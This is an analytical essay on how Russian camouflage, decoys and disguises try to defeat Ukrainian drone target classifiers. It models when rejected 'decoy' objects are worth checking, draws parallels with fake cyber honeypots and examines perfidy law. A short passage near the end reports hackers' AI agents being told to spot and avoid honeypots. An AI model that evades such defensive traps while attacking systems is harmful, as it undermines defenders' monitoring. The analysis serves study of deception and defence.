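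In late May 2026, photographs appeared of Russian Ural and KAMAZ trucks with white zebra stripes or leaf-like swirls painted over their dark green, even on the wheels. Ukraine had recently stepped up its attacks on supply vehicles up to 200 km behind the front, partly with the Hornet, a US-made polystyrene drone that reportedly costs $6,000. According to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, experts think the paint is meant to confuse the AI on such drones.

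The name for these patterns, "dazzle", comes from ship camouflage in the First World War. Submarine crews had to estimate a ship's speed and heading by eye, and bold shapes made those estimates unreliable, as Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University explains in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026). The crews still knew they were looking at a ship, whereas the Russian painters presumably want the software not to recognise a truck at all.

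If tyres and stripes work, they do so through novelty rejection, since neither makes a vehicle look like a decoy or a wreck. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that an algorithm learns from very many labelled pictures to associate colours, patterns and textures with each label. For Russian trucks, those pictures would mostly show green paint and perhaps the "Z" symbol of the invasion. A striped truck keeps its shape but loses the familiar colours and textures, so its score for "truck" drops, perhaps below the threshold. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin calls such a truck "out of distribution", meaning it no longer resembles the training images.

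Ukraine could lower the threshold, but the trucks share roads with civilian traffic. De Cubber points out that a detector trained on military buses should not generalize to school buses.

### Who would miss a striped truck

Humphreys says that a human can easily detect the disguise, and the trucks are far more conspicuous than they were in plain green. Brave1, the Ukrainian initiative behind much of the country's new military technology, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises drone strikes, but some experts suspect that the Hornet can find and attack targets on its own.

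Requiring a human to authorise each strike does more to prevent wrong strikes than missed trucks. The Hornet's operator reportedly selects an object, which the AI may have flagged, and the drone then flies into it. That could let one operator oversee several drones. An operator who watches all the video will notice a zebra-striped truck immediately, but one who mostly waits for the software to flag objects may never see it. Newdick likewise expects the paint to matter during the automated search rather than the final attack, and only where Ukrainians are unlikely to see the trucks themselves.

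The stripes convey no false story and can help only by keeping the truck off the operator's list. Armies usually think about deception differently. US doctrine, as Ryan and Singer summarise it, treats the enemy's surveillance system as a channel for feeding a false story to a commander, who is the real target.

The sensor matters as much as the operator. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, told the reporters that paint would offer very little protection against a drone that relies mainly on thermal imaging, because it does not change how a vehicle looks in infrared. Newdick says more cautiously that infrared sensors may be unaffected, especially at longer wavelengths. Nick Reynolds of the British think tank RUSI adds that the effect depends on how the drone combines its cameras and on whether the Russians have paired the paint with thermal camouflage.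 The Dutch experiments with military vehicles give the sceptics some support, because the patterns lost much of their effect on a different sensor. But those patterns were faint and digital, whereas the stripes on a truck are bold and physically painted on.

### Retraining, and the stripes as a mark

Humphreys expects any one paint job to have a "brief shelf life". Ukraine would have to retrain its classifier on thousands of images of striped trucks, and Russia could then change the pattern and restart the cycle. RFE/RL suggests that this cycle may already have begun, because the swirls look different from the earlier zebra stripes, but that seems doubtful. Newdick described both patterns on 1 June, only days after the first pictures, so different painters may have produced them.

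The cycle favours Russia if each new pattern takes a few cans of paint and each retraining takes weeks. Moore similarly worried that programmers could spend a great deal of time on computer vision and gain very little once a new pattern appeared. But Newdick notes that developers can also train algorithms on artificial images, so Ukraine could presumably put thousands of random patterns on a digital model of a KAMAZ truck instead of waiting to photograph thousands of striped ones. If the classifier then learns to rely on the truck's shape, it may recognise the truck even in patterns that were not in its training images. Newdick thinks it is unclear how hard an endless supply of patterns would be to overcome, and nobody has published a test.

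Ukraine could also train its drones to look for the stripes. Nothing else on the battlefield looks like them, so a striped truck would be "confirmed hostile by default", as Newdick puts it. This could leave the truck worse off than one in plain green. On a road full of civilian lorries, it is hard to tell which ones are military, and the stripes would make it obvious. Marijan warns that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern might also flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. The person who authorises the strike would then have to catch the mistake.

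It is not known whether the paint has saved any trucks. The reports from May and June 2026 give no figures for painted trucks hit or spared, and Brave1 said only that Russia keeps testing new camouflage and Ukraine keeps adapting. One of the Russian bloggers who publicised the paint thought it unlikely to affect modern algorithms, but added that "only actual combat experience will tell for sure".

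Even drivers with combat experience might not know whether the stripes work, because surviving a month in a striped truck is very weak evidence that they do. Suppose drones hit 4% of plain trucks in a week and 3% of striped ones, which would be a useful reduction in losses for an army with thousands of trucks. To distinguish that difference from chance with reasonable confidence, an analyst would need a week's records for about 5,000 trucks of each kind, and the two groups would have to use the same roads at the same times.

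### Decoy drones that carry warheads

There is very little documentation from the war in Ukraine of real weapons passing for decoys or wrecks, which requires imitation in a way that being rejected by software as unfamiliar does not. No well-documented case has come to light of the enemy examining a working tank, gun or launcher and dismissing it as a dummy. The best-documented real weapon that looks like a decoy is Russia's foam Gerbera drone, which was designed as a decoy.

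When Russia started sending decoys with its armed Shahed drones, Ukraine had no way of rejecting them. A person familiar with the Russian programme told the Associated Press, for *Operation False Target*, that the decoys were meant to create "complete uncertainty". Ihnat, the Ukrainian air force spokesman, said each drone was "just a point on the radar" with a speed, direction and altitude. A Ukrainian gunner who had shot down about a dozen drones, one of them stuffed with rags and foam, said that crews find out what is inside only afterwards. Ukraine therefore tried to jam or shoot down everything, which left Russia no reject class to exploit.

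In February 2025, the Ukrainian communications specialist Serhii Beskrestnov published photographs of a crashed Gerbera, a white foam decoy drone, and the warhead from inside it. He said the decoys now carried 3 to 5 kg of explosives, compared with 50 kg on a Shahed. Euromaidan Press' *Russia equips decoy Gerbera drones with explosive payloads* quotes the Ukrainian defence site Militarnyi, which wrote that the warhead installation looked crude and might be a local modification. Militarnyi also wrote that demining units and mobile fire teams "will no longer be able to ignore the Gerberas".

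That comment is the best evidence that anyone had been ignoring the decoys. It does not fit easily with the gunner's account, though a crew close enough to see white foam may have recognised a Gerbera and saved its ammunition for a Shahed. The danger may have been greater on the ground, where deminers or curious villagers approach crashed drones. In Euromaidan Press' *Missiles can't stop them all*, Ihnat cites the charges found in decoys as a reason not to touch the debris.

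Later reports suggest that arming the Gerbera became more common, but not that Russia did it mainly to deceive:

- In July 2025, the spokesman Serhii Bratchuk of the Ukrainian Volunteer Army said that armed Gerberas were showing up more and more. In his account, quoted in Espreso's *Russian forces attach warheads to decoy drones, turning them into attack weapons* (2025), the Russians wanted more strike drones.
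- The aviation expert Valeriy Romanenko thought the armed version much less dangerous than a Shahed because it is slow, aims poorly and carries little explosive. He said in NV's *Gerbera drones pose little threat to Kyiv unless used in large numbers* (2025) that it mostly threatens areas near the front.
- By June 2026 the Gerbera was still primarily a decoy, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026), which puts the warhead at up to 2.5 kg.

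These reports are evidence that real weapons can look exactly like known decoys, and that defenders then stop treating the decoys as harmless. They are not evidence of a successful deception, because none of them describes an armed Gerbera that got through after a crew dismissed it. The reports on the larger Gerbera-2 don't describe such a case either.

Retraining a classifier on more pictures of the Gerbera drone cannot teach it which ones are armed, because the warheads are inside, where a camera can't see them. The classifier might identify every Gerbera correctly and still be wrong to label them all "decoy". Unarmed Gerberas can also be useful to Russia. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russians have begun using Gerbera drone as FPV carrier* (2026) reports the first one found to have carried a smaller drone, and RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense official explains how Russia upgraded its Gerbera drones*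 (2026) adds scouting, dropping leaflets and relaying signals for Shaheds. A Gerbera that relays signals is worth shooting down even if it carries no explosive. If the software ignored it as a decoy, it would have recognised the drone correctly but applied the wrong rule for responding to it.

Russia may have created an opportunity to disguise real air-to-air missiles as fakes. It began fitting real R-60 missiles to some Shahed drones in late 2025 and has since added mock-ups. Beskrestnov, by now a defence ministry adviser, expects every interceptor unit to go after such an "important" target, and says in Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses* that it is important to find ways of recognising the fakes. If Ukraine learns to recognise the mock-ups and becomes less wary of drones carrying them, Russia would have a reason to make real missiles look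 like mock-ups. This is an inference, and nobody has reported Russia doing so.

### Wrecks, haystacks and a tank crew

The most elaborate story about a wreck comes from Russia's state newspaper, in *Российский экипаж полгода укрывался под танком Т-72 в Константиновке* (Тихонов, 2026). According to the article, a heavily armoured T-72 with a special structure in place of its turret lost a track behind Ukrainian lines at Kostiantynivka in December 2025. The Ukrainians assumed that the crew was dead, but the men dug a shelter under the tank, received food by drone and blocked every gap to hide their heat from thermal cameras. For about six months they reported troop movements and drone launch sites. Repeated losses in one small area made the Ukrainians suspicious, and they began attacking the tank from morning to night. The crew left at the end of June.

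The article retells a report by a war correspondent, whom it calls an old friend of the brigade, and cites no Ukrainian source. Its claims that the tank withstood about 150 drones and that the crew's information led to the destruction of 50 heavy drones read like propaganda. A disabled tank may well have sheltered some soldiers for a while, but the claimed six months and results need better evidence.

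Even if the whole account is true, the Ukrainians had classified the tank correctly, since it could not move and the newspaper mentions no gun. They wrongly assumed that nobody was under it. A "wreck" label would have been accurate and would still have helped the crew if it led drone operators to stop looking. The damage the crew caused eventually gave them away.

A working weapon can also pass for destroyed without any disguise. In a discussion of Russian Lancet drones that hit artillery without damaging it, RUSI's *Spiking The Guns* (2024) quotes an officer who had seen his gun "destroyed" several times online while it remained in good order. A rule to ignore weapons already recorded as destroyed would have excluded the gun after the first video. Russia evidently attacked it again, so at least some Russian units had not removed it from their targets or had never heard that it was reported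 destroyed.

In February 2026, a Ukrainian drone crew filmed Russian soldiers setting fire to their own van while drones were tracking it. Litnarovych (2026), in *Russian Troops Burn Their Own Vehicle to Escape Ukrainian FPV Drone Strike*, reports the Ukrainian unit's explanation that the soldiers wanted to avoid a strike. They may have hoped the drones would leave a burning vehicle alone, but this is a guess, and a van on fire is no longer working equipment in disguise.

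Attempts to disguise equipment as scenery are mostly known because they failed. ArmyInform's *A Trojan haystack* (2026) describes how Ukrainian pilots noticed a haystack with a door in it, struck it, and found that the Russians had been keeping a quad bike inside. Litnarovych's *Ukrainian Drone Operators Outwit Russian Camouflage, Blow Concealed Tank, Video* describes another video, in which a drone crew spots and hits a tank under a thick layer of branches. People noticed the disguise in both cases, and neither report mentions a classifier. Part of the difficulty is that even a convincing disguise is suspicious if it has only recently appeared. The Ukrainian Armed Forces' *How to Protect Yourself from Enemy Drones* (2024) warns infantry that the enemy reviews its photographs and video, and will detect objects that appear or disappear even if it missed them at first.

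These videos can't show how often such disguises fail, because a unit that hits a haystack with a quad bike inside has footage to publish, while a unit that flies past one doesn't know it has anything to report. The side that hid the quad bike has good reason to keep quiet. Social media posts don't reliably fill the gap. In 2023 a popular video seemed to show a Ukrainian tank disguised as a house, but Swann (2023), in *No, Ukraine’s military is not camouflaging tanks as houses*, found that it dated from 2020 and showed a car that a craftsman had turned into a "house on wheels".

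### Dummies beside hidden weapons

On 2 December 2026, Ukraine's 42nd Brigade released footage of a dummy of the Kozerog, a Russian mobile launcher. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* reports the brigade's account. When Russian artillery fires, Ukrainian drone operators looking for the weapon may first find a dummy in plain view, while the real firing position is close by and much better hidden. The brigade's spokesman, Oleksii Falin, also described a damaged tank that the Russians had camouflaged to look like the one that had just fired, while the working tank stood in a separate shelter nearby.

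The dummy here is meant to fool drone operators into taking it for a real weapon, which is the ordinary use of a decoy. The damaged tank is the reverse of a real tank disguised as a wreck, and software that could reliably recognise wrecks would have helped the Ukrainians.

But even a dummy that the enemy has recognised might protect the real equipment near it. An operator who identifies a fake launcher may dismiss the whole position as a decoy site and fly on. Software that skips known decoy positions would miss the real equipment there on every pass. Falin does not describe this happening, so it is an inference from how the dummies are placed.

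Whether an observer who recognises a dummy should search nearby or move on depends on where the enemy tends to place dummies. In an invented example, ten of 100 tree lines hide a gun. If the enemy puts dummies beside six of the guns and in nine of the 90 empty tree lines, six of the 15 dummies have a gun nearby, so finding a dummy raises the chance of a gun from 10% to 40%. If the enemy instead uses dummies to draw fire away from the guns, with one beside a gun and 27 in empty tree lines, the chance falls to under 4%. A recognised dummy is therefore evidence about its surroundings, and a classifier that labels it "decoy" and discards it loses that evidence.

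If shells have just come from a tree line and the only launcher there is a dummy, something else must have fired them. In the Kozerog case, an operator who knew about the shelling would therefore have good reason to keep searching, but software that received only the image would not.

Some evidence suggests that an enemy who recognises dummies becomes more careful. An anonymous Ukrainian decoy maker complained in Ukrainska Pravda's *Destroy me quickly* that careless use of dummies makes the Russians reconnoitre more thoroughly instead of firing haphazardly. He wanted the army to use dummies better and had no obvious reason to invent this drawback. Viktor Talanov, who designs inflatable decoys, says in Litnarovych's *How This 100-Year-Old War Trick Is Outsmarting Russian Drones in Ukraine* that doubt slows decisions even when an operator rightly suspects a fake, which gives a hidden gun nearby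 more time to leave. Talanov has decoys to sell, but the two claims are compatible, since a more thorough search also takes longer.

Video quality limits how thorough a search can be. According to the Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability*, jamming and the threat from air defences have pushed both sides towards cheap reconnaissance drones with low-resolution video. Decoys can therefore be less realistic. Real weapons should also be easier to mistake for decoys, because the details that distinguish them blur first.

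An officer of Ukraine's 33rd Brigade told the BBC that his side quickly removes real mortars after firing and leaves decoys in their place, so that the Russians fire back at the decoys. The officer did not mention later putting real mortars back where the Russians had learned to expect decoys, which would repeat the swap at Munassib.

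## How many disguised targets it takes before rejected objects must be checked

If only one launcher is disguised as a decoy, the enemy has little reason to search the objects it has rejected. But if the disguise works, the side using it will want to disguise more launchers, and each one makes the rejected objects more worth searching. Whether wider use makes the deception fail depends on how many real vehicles end up among the rejected objects and how much effort it takes to check them.

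### The share of rejected objects that are real

Suppose the adversary has R real vehicles and D decoys in the field. The classifier gives the label "decoy" to a share a of the decoys and a share b of the real vehicles. The chance that an object with this label is real is

P(real | "decoy") = bR / (bR + aD)

Take 100 real vehicles and 100 decoys, and a classifier that labels 95% of the decoys and 2% of the real vehicles "decoy". It rejects 95 decoys and 2 real vehicles, so about 2% of the rejected objects are real. (The two figures of 2% match only because there are as many decoys as vehicles. With 30 decoys, nearly 7% of the rejected objects would be real.)

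If the adversary disguises a share s of its vehicles, b becomes an average of two rates:

b = (1 − s)m + sh

Here m is the share of plain vehicles labelled "decoy" and h is the share of disguised vehicles given that label. With 40 vehicles disguised and h at 80%, the classifier rejects, on average, 32 disguised vehicles and 1.2 of the 60 plain ones. It also rejects 95 decoys, for a total of 128.2 objects. About 26% of the objects labelled "decoy" are therefore real vehicles, even though the classifier recognises decoys as well as before.

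### When a check pays

A check here means a closer look, by a drone or an analyst, that always reveals whether the object is real. If it costs c and finding a real target is worth v, the average gain from checking one rejected object is P × v − c, so checking pays when

P > c / v

If checking a rejected object uses 1 unit of resources and finding a real target is worth 20 units, checking breaks even when 5% of rejected objects are real. At 2%, each check loses about 0.6 units on average, and at 26% it gains about 4.2.

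The adversary reaches the 5% threshold long before it has disguised 40 vehicles. Three disguised vehicles bring the share to 4.4%, and a fourth brings it to 5.1%. To stay below the threshold, the adversary can therefore disguise only three vehicles in a hundred, unless it puts out more decoys.

| Decoys in the field | Share of rejected objects that are real, with no disguises | Disguised vehicles, out of 100, at which checking pays |
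|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6.6% | None needed |
| 100 | 2.1% | 4 |
| 300 | 0.7% | 17 |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 62 |

So the more decoys an adversary has, the more real vehicles it can disguise before anyone has a reason to check rejected objects. With ten decoys per vehicle, it could disguise more than half its force before reaching that point, though it would have to build all the decoys and keep them believable.

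The threshold also depends on the price of weapons. If destroying a vehicle is worth 30 and the missile costs 10, the net value is the 20 used so far. The table again uses 100 decoys and changes one price at a time.

| Situation | Cost of a look | Cost of the weapon | Best action, and when it starts to pay | Disguised vehicles needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1 | 10 | Look first, above 5% | 4 |
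| Scarce missiles | 1 | 25 | Look first, above 20% | 28 |
| Cheap reconnaissance drones | 0.2 | 10 | Look first, above 1% | None |
| Cheap attack drones | 1 | 1 | Attack without looking, above 3.3% | 2 |

When an army is short of missiles, firing one at a tank means not firing it at something else. Finding another tank then helps the army little, so the adversary can disguise 27 vehicles before checking rejected objects becomes worthwhile. This is a problem for designers, because the armies that benefit most from a decoy class also have the least reason to check what it rejects.

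### Checking at random

These thresholds take the number of disguised targets as given, but the side disguising them chooses that number, partly in response to its opponent's checks. If the opponent never checks rejected objects, disguising everything is attractive. Checking every rejected object makes the disguises useless, so the first side stops making them and the checks are no longer worthwhile. Each side would exploit any fixed rule the other adopted. Game theorists call this an inspection game, and it usually ends with both sides acting partly at random.

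Let the searching army check a random share q of the objects it has rejected. Suppose it destroys every real vehicle that it finds or that the classifier labels correctly. A disguise then saves a vehicle only if it changes the label and nobody checks. If losing a vehicle costs the adversary L and a disguise costs k, including lost mobility, the disguise pays when

(h − m)(1 − q)L > k

With h at 80%, m at 2%, L at 20 and k at 4, the left side is 15.6 × (1 − q), which equals the right side when q is about 74%. If the searching army checks less than that, every vehicle should be disguised, and if it checks more, none should be.

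When exactly 5% of rejected objects are real, the searching army does equally well by checking them or ignoring them. This happens when the adversary disguises about 3.8% of its vehicles. The army's share of 74% and the adversary's share of 3.8% form an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its own share alone.

In that equilibrium, the classifier rejects 95 decoys and 5 real vehicles on average. The army checks about 74 of these 100 objects and finds 3.7 real vehicles, which are worth only as much as the resources spent on checking. On average 1.3 vehicles escape, compared with 2 without disguises or checks, so the adversary loses slightly more vehicles and has also spent resources on disguises. Both sides would be better off if vehicles could not be disguised as decoys.

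In this game, making disguises cheaper does not lead the adversary to use more of them. If k falls from 4 to 1, the adversary still disguises 3.8% of its vehicles, but the searching army has to check 94% of the rejected objects instead of 74%. If k rises above 15.6, the adversary never gains from disguising vehicles, and the army does not need to check any rejected objects.

The result depends most on whether the army can check enough of the rejected objects. Suppose it has drones for only 30% of them. Each disguise then gains the adversary about 10.9 for a cost of 4, so the adversary disguises all 100 vehicles. The classifier labels 80 of them "decoy", the checks find 24, and 56 escape. Nearly half of the rejected objects are now real, but the army still can't check more than 30% of them. If it has enough missiles, it could fire at the rejected objects without checking them.

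The checks also have to be reliable. If they identify only half of the disguised vehicles that the classifier rejected, even checking every rejected object falls short of the 74% catch rate needed to deter the adversary. Vehicles that drive away before the drone arrives also lower the catch rate.

The game also assumes that each side knows the other's costs and roughly how often the other disguises or checks. An army that never checks its rejected objects can't know how many are real, but it could estimate the share from a random sample. If it checks 59 objects from a large number of rejected ones and all are decoys, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% are real, until the adversary changes its mix.

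The game treats all rejected objects as alike, which is unfair to the searching army. Some have higher tank scores than others, or stand where shells have just been fired. Checking those first would find more real vehicles for the same number of looks, though the adversary may learn which objects get checked and avoid standing out.

### Computers that pretend to be decoys

The closest parallel that researchers have studied comes from computer security. A honeypot is a computer set up to be attacked so that its owners can record how the attackers work. Hackers try to avoid honeypots, which expose their methods and are hard to use for attacking other computers. *Defending Cyberspace with Fake Honeypots* (Rowe, Custy and Duong, 2007) proposed protecting ordinary computers by making them look like honeypots. The defender is like an army that disguises its tanks as decoys, and the hacker is like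 the army looking for targets.

The disguise consists of clues that hackers associate with honeypots, such as traces of monitoring software, slow responses and suspiciously few files. Rowe and colleagues worked out when a hacker who notices such clues should leave. In their example, examining a computer takes 1 minute and breaking into it takes another 30. A hacker who thinks there is a 50% chance that the computer is a honeypot should give up if more than about 18 minutes of work remain, because another computer is probably a better use of the time.

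They then asked when a hacker should test whether an apparent honeypot is fake. If fake honeypots make up 10% of all computers, testing is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 26 seconds, and a good test would probably take much longer. They concluded that fakes are very useful when they make up 10% of computers or less, but that hackers would find it worthwhile to test for them at 50% or more.

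This is the same self-limiting effect as with tanks, but the figures come from assumed costs and should not be applied to a battlefield. A hacker who wants any computer loses little by moving to the next one. An army may also move on to an easier target, unless it needs to silence the particular gun shelling it.

Another benefit, Rowe and colleagues pointed out, is that real honeypots become more effective if hackers learn to ignore the clues. Disguised tanks could similarly force the enemy to check decoys that it had learned to recognise. The gain from the disguises would then include the enemy's wasted checks as well as the tanks that escape. The inspection game leaves out this gain because it counts only the adversary's own losses and costs.

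Rowe and colleagues also ran a 46-week experiment on the open internet. Attacks on their machines generally became fewer and less varied, with a sharp fall in the first six weeks, while they were making the clues more obvious. But they had no similar machines without clues to compare, and attackers may lose interest in a computer that is no longer new. The machines were also real honeypots, so the experiment didn't test whether the clues would protect an ordinary computer. Rowe and colleagues called the results inconclusive.

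*Honeypot Deception Tactics*, a later paper, describes something closer to the swap at Munassib. In it, Rowe suggests that a real system installed where attackers have already found a honeypot may be protected by the old honeypot's reputation.

### Signalling games

Carroll and Grosu (2011), in *A game theoretic investigation of deception in network security*, modelled the choice of disguise as a signalling game, in which one player knows something the other doesn't and sends a signal about it that may be false. The defender knows which computers are honeypots and decides how each one should look. The attacker sees only the appearance, forms a belief about whether the computer is real, and decides whether to attack.

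*A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2017) explains why this game has no equilibrium in which every computer looks like what it is. The attacker would avoid the honeypots and attack the rest, so the defender would start disguising its computers. In the other equilibria, either all computers send the same signal, or the defender mixes signals so that a computer's appearance partly reveals what it is.

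Carroll and Grosu let the defender change appearances at no cost, which is unrealistic for a computer and much more so for a tank. The survey describes a later model by Çeker and colleagues in which disguises have a cost. For some costs, that model has truthful equilibria, in which the defender disguises nothing, much as disguising stops in the inspection game once k exceeds 15.6.

A numerical version by Pawlick and Zhu (2015), in *Deception by Design*, shows how abruptly behaviour can change. Their attacker gains 15 from breaking into a normal computer, loses 22 on a honeypot and gets nothing for staying away. If appearances reveal nothing, attacking pays when

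15(1 − x) > 22x

where x is the share of honeypots. The attacker should attack everything while x is below about 40% and nothing once it is above. A defender who adds one honeypot per hundred machines at that point goes from having every computer attacked to having none attacked. The 5% threshold for checking works in the same way, except that it makes an army start acting instead of stop.

Pawlick and Zhu then gave the attacker a detector that sometimes notices a disguise, and solved the game for networks with 10%, 40% and 80% honeypots. In the 40% network, there was an equilibrium in which both players followed fixed rules when the detector was useless or perfect, but not when it was only partly reliable. The partly reliable case is consistent with the argument for checking at random.

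*Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) finds that a detector that catches most deceptions encourages honesty more than one that rarely raises a false alarm. An army that wants to discourage disguises should therefore probably prefer checks that miss few real tanks, even if they sometimes mistake a dummy for one. But a deceiver can sometimes gain from facing a very accurate detector.

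Real opponents are unlikely to begin by calculating an equilibrium, but they might reach one through experience. In *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (2025), players who repeatedly choose the best response to the other side's past play reach the defender's preferred equilibrium, provided that the share of honeypots stays close to its best value. However, the proof assumes that the two sides can observe each other's play, and an army rarely learns about the disguised tanks it missed.

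### What later tests have measured

Miah, Gutierrez and colleagues, in *Concealing Cyber-Decoys using Two-Sided Feature Deception Games*, modelled a defender who disguises both honeypots and real machines. Aggarwal, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Decoys in Cybersecurity*, then tested the idea by asking 48 volunteers with some knowledge of computer security to steal files from a simulated network of 20 real machines and 20 honeypots. One group faced undisguised machines, another faced honeypots disguised as real machines, and a third faced disguises on both.

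Both groups that faced disguises aimed a larger share of their attacks at honeypots than the group that faced none. Disguising the real machines as well raised that share further, but the additional increase was not statistically significant. Participants' scores also did not differ significantly between the groups.

This is weak evidence for or against fake honeypots. The groups were small, and no group faced a network where only the real machines were disguised. Aggarwal and colleagues also raised the success rate of attacks on the disguised real machines from 40% to 80%, because honeypots are usually easy to break into. A defender who copies a decoy's weaknesses may lose some of what the disguise gains. For example, a tank crew that keeps its engine cold to look like a dummy might not be able to drive away in time.

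The volunteers could spend 10 seconds on a command that estimated whether a machine was a honeypot, although it was only 50% reliable. They used it quite often, but said afterwards that it was not worth the time. People may therefore check more than the arithmetic justifies, at least when a check is quick and a mistake loses them points.

Fake honeypots were still in development seventeen years after they were first proposed. Landsborough, Rowe and colleagues (2024), in *WiP*, describe plans to copy the clues of well-known honeypots onto working machines and test them against simulated attacks. They also report that, in a game model with disguises on both sides, there was only a small advantage when all changes cost the same.

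Malicious software has been easier to fool than people. Some malware checks whether it is running in an analysis environment, a computer that researchers use to study malware, and does nothing if it finds signs of one. *Scarecrow* describes a program that makes ordinary computers look like these environments, and reports that it deactivated 89.56% of the evasive malware samples tested. This is the best measured result for disguising something real as something the enemy avoids. The malware follows a fixed rule and nobody checks its rejections, so it resembles a weapon that rejects every object it labels "decoy".

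The disguise does not work on malware that makes no such checks. According to *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021), just over 40% of samples collected in 2020 used at least one evasive technique, up from about 30% in 2016. Malware authors could also remove the checks if their malware kept failing on ordinary computers, but that would expose it to researchers again.

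Hackers have begun to give their AI agents a similar rule. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an agent that recognised 97% of common honeypots when its instructions listed the telltale signs and 19% when they didn't, and another project in which agents could skip machines they suspected. In the *Honeyval* (2026) tests, agents could leave if they thought they had found a honeypot. One of them, Google's Gemini CLI, often flagged honeypots, but it flagged undisguised real applications at a similarly high rate. When agents took a machine for a honeypot, slow replies were among the signs they repeatedly cited. Rowe and colleagues had suggested in 2007 that slow replies could be used to disguise real machines.

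## Disguise as civilian objects and the law of war

A target classifier may reject objects it labels "decoy" and objects it labels "civilian lorry" in the same way. If an army starts attacking these objects anyway, its mistakes waste missiles in the first case and kill lorry drivers in the second. The law of war treats the two cases very differently, both for the army that uses the disguise and for the army that has to recognise it.

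### Ruses and perfidy

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that covers wars between states. Article 37 (in the text published by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs) permits ruses of war, acts that mislead an enemy without breaking the law of war. Its examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes this law, counts paint, nets and smoke as camouflage, so the zebra stripes on Russian trucks are lawful.

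The same article prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. An act is perfidious if it leads the enemy to believe that the law entitles him to protection, or obliges him to give it, and if the deceiver intends to betray that belief. The article's examples include feigning civilian status, surrender or wounds. Whether a deception is perfidious therefore depends on why the enemy holds fire. A soldier ignores a dummy gun to save ammunition, but he lets an ambulance through because the law requires it.

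Customary law binds even states that never joined the Protocol, such as the United States. In *Study on customary international humanitarian law*, Henckaerts sets out the rules that the Red Cross derived from state practice. They permit ruses but ban killing, injuring or capturing by perfidy, in both civil wars and wars between states. The US Defense Department, however, writes in its manual that winning an enemy's confidence through perfidy to capture people "may not be prohibited", as quoted in Cyber Law Toolkit's *Perfidy and ruses of war*.

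The rule for emblems is stricter. Article 38 and customary law forbid improper use of the red cross or red crescent even if no one is hurt.

### Four disguises

| Disguise | Used only to avoid attack | Used to kill from | Who pays if the enemy stops ignoring such objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun as a dummy gun | Lawful | Lawful | The enemy, in wasted missiles |
| Tank as a wreck | Lawful | Lawful, unless the crew feigns wounds or surrender | Mostly the enemy, but also anyone sheltering in a wreck |
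| Launcher as a civilian lorry | Disputed | Generally perfidy | Civilian drivers |
| Launcher as an ambulance | Unlawful | Unlawful, and also perfidy | Patients and medics |

A real gun disguised as a dummy is the easy legal case, because a dummy is also military equipment and has no legal protection for an enemy to respect.

A tank disguised as a wreck is a slightly harder case, because a lawyer could argue that its crew is falsely claiming legal protection. Article 52 limits attacks to objects that contribute to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage, and destroying a burnt-out hull may offer none. The argument seems weak. Armies mostly ignore wrecks because hitting them is pointless, and the examples in Article 37 all describe people pretending to be something they are not. The crew would violate Article 37 if they lay beside the tank as if wounded and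 then opened fire.

An enemy who recognises a launcher disguised as a civilian lorry may attack it, subject to the usual limits on harm to civilians nearby. Canada's manual, as quoted in the Lieber Institute's *Operation Spider Web and Instrumentalizing Civilian Objects* (2025), treats civilian vehicles as military objectives if they contain combatants, military equipment or supplies. If the crew uses the disguise to get close to enemy soldiers and kills them, it has feigned civilian status in the way Article 37 describes. The Sunshields at El Alamein did not raise this problem, because they imitated army lorries, which the Germans could lawfully bomb.

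A military vehicle disguised as an ambulance breaks the law as soon as it drives off under a false red cross, even if it never fires. In *Perfidy in Non-International Armed Conflicts*, Jackson counts abuse of protected status among the most egregious violations and gives the example of an ambulance bomb used against an Iraqi police station in January 2011.

### Hiding without killing

Lawyers disagree most about whether a crew may disguise its launcher as a civilian lorry solely to avoid drone attacks, if it removes the disguise before firing.

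Article 37 bans killing, injuring or capturing by perfidy, but not perfidy itself. A US Army course text, reposted as Integrated Publishing's *Treachery and Perfidy*, says the Red Cross could not win support for an absolute ban when states negotiated the treaty. On this reading, a crew that hides to survive the journey has not killed anyone by perfidy.

The opposing argument is that the launcher might never have fired without the disguise. It survives the week because drone crews mistake it for a grocery lorry, and its fire then kills soldiers at a base 100 km away. Article 37 doesn't specify how closely the killing must follow the deception, or whether the people killed must be the people who were deceived.

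Article 44 gives part of an answer by requiring combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians during an attack and during any "military operation preparatory to an attack". Driving to a firing position very likely counts as preparatory, but staying parked in a barn for a month probably does not. The article applies to people rather than vehicles, so a crew in full uniform might claim to have complied even though nobody outside the fake lorry could see the uniforms. The article also relaxes the duty where the nature of the fighting makes it impossible, provided that the combatants carry their arms openly, which a crew concealing a launcher is hardly doing.

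Some scholars find the present rule too weak. *Toward Clarifying the Gap Between Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses* argues that the rule fails to stop malicious appeals to legal protection, which is its purpose. *The Case for Attempted Perfidy* (2023) argues for outlawing attempts as well. That change would cover a crew that fired from a vehicle disguised as a civilian lorry and missed, but it might not cover a crew that used the disguise only to avoid being attacked.

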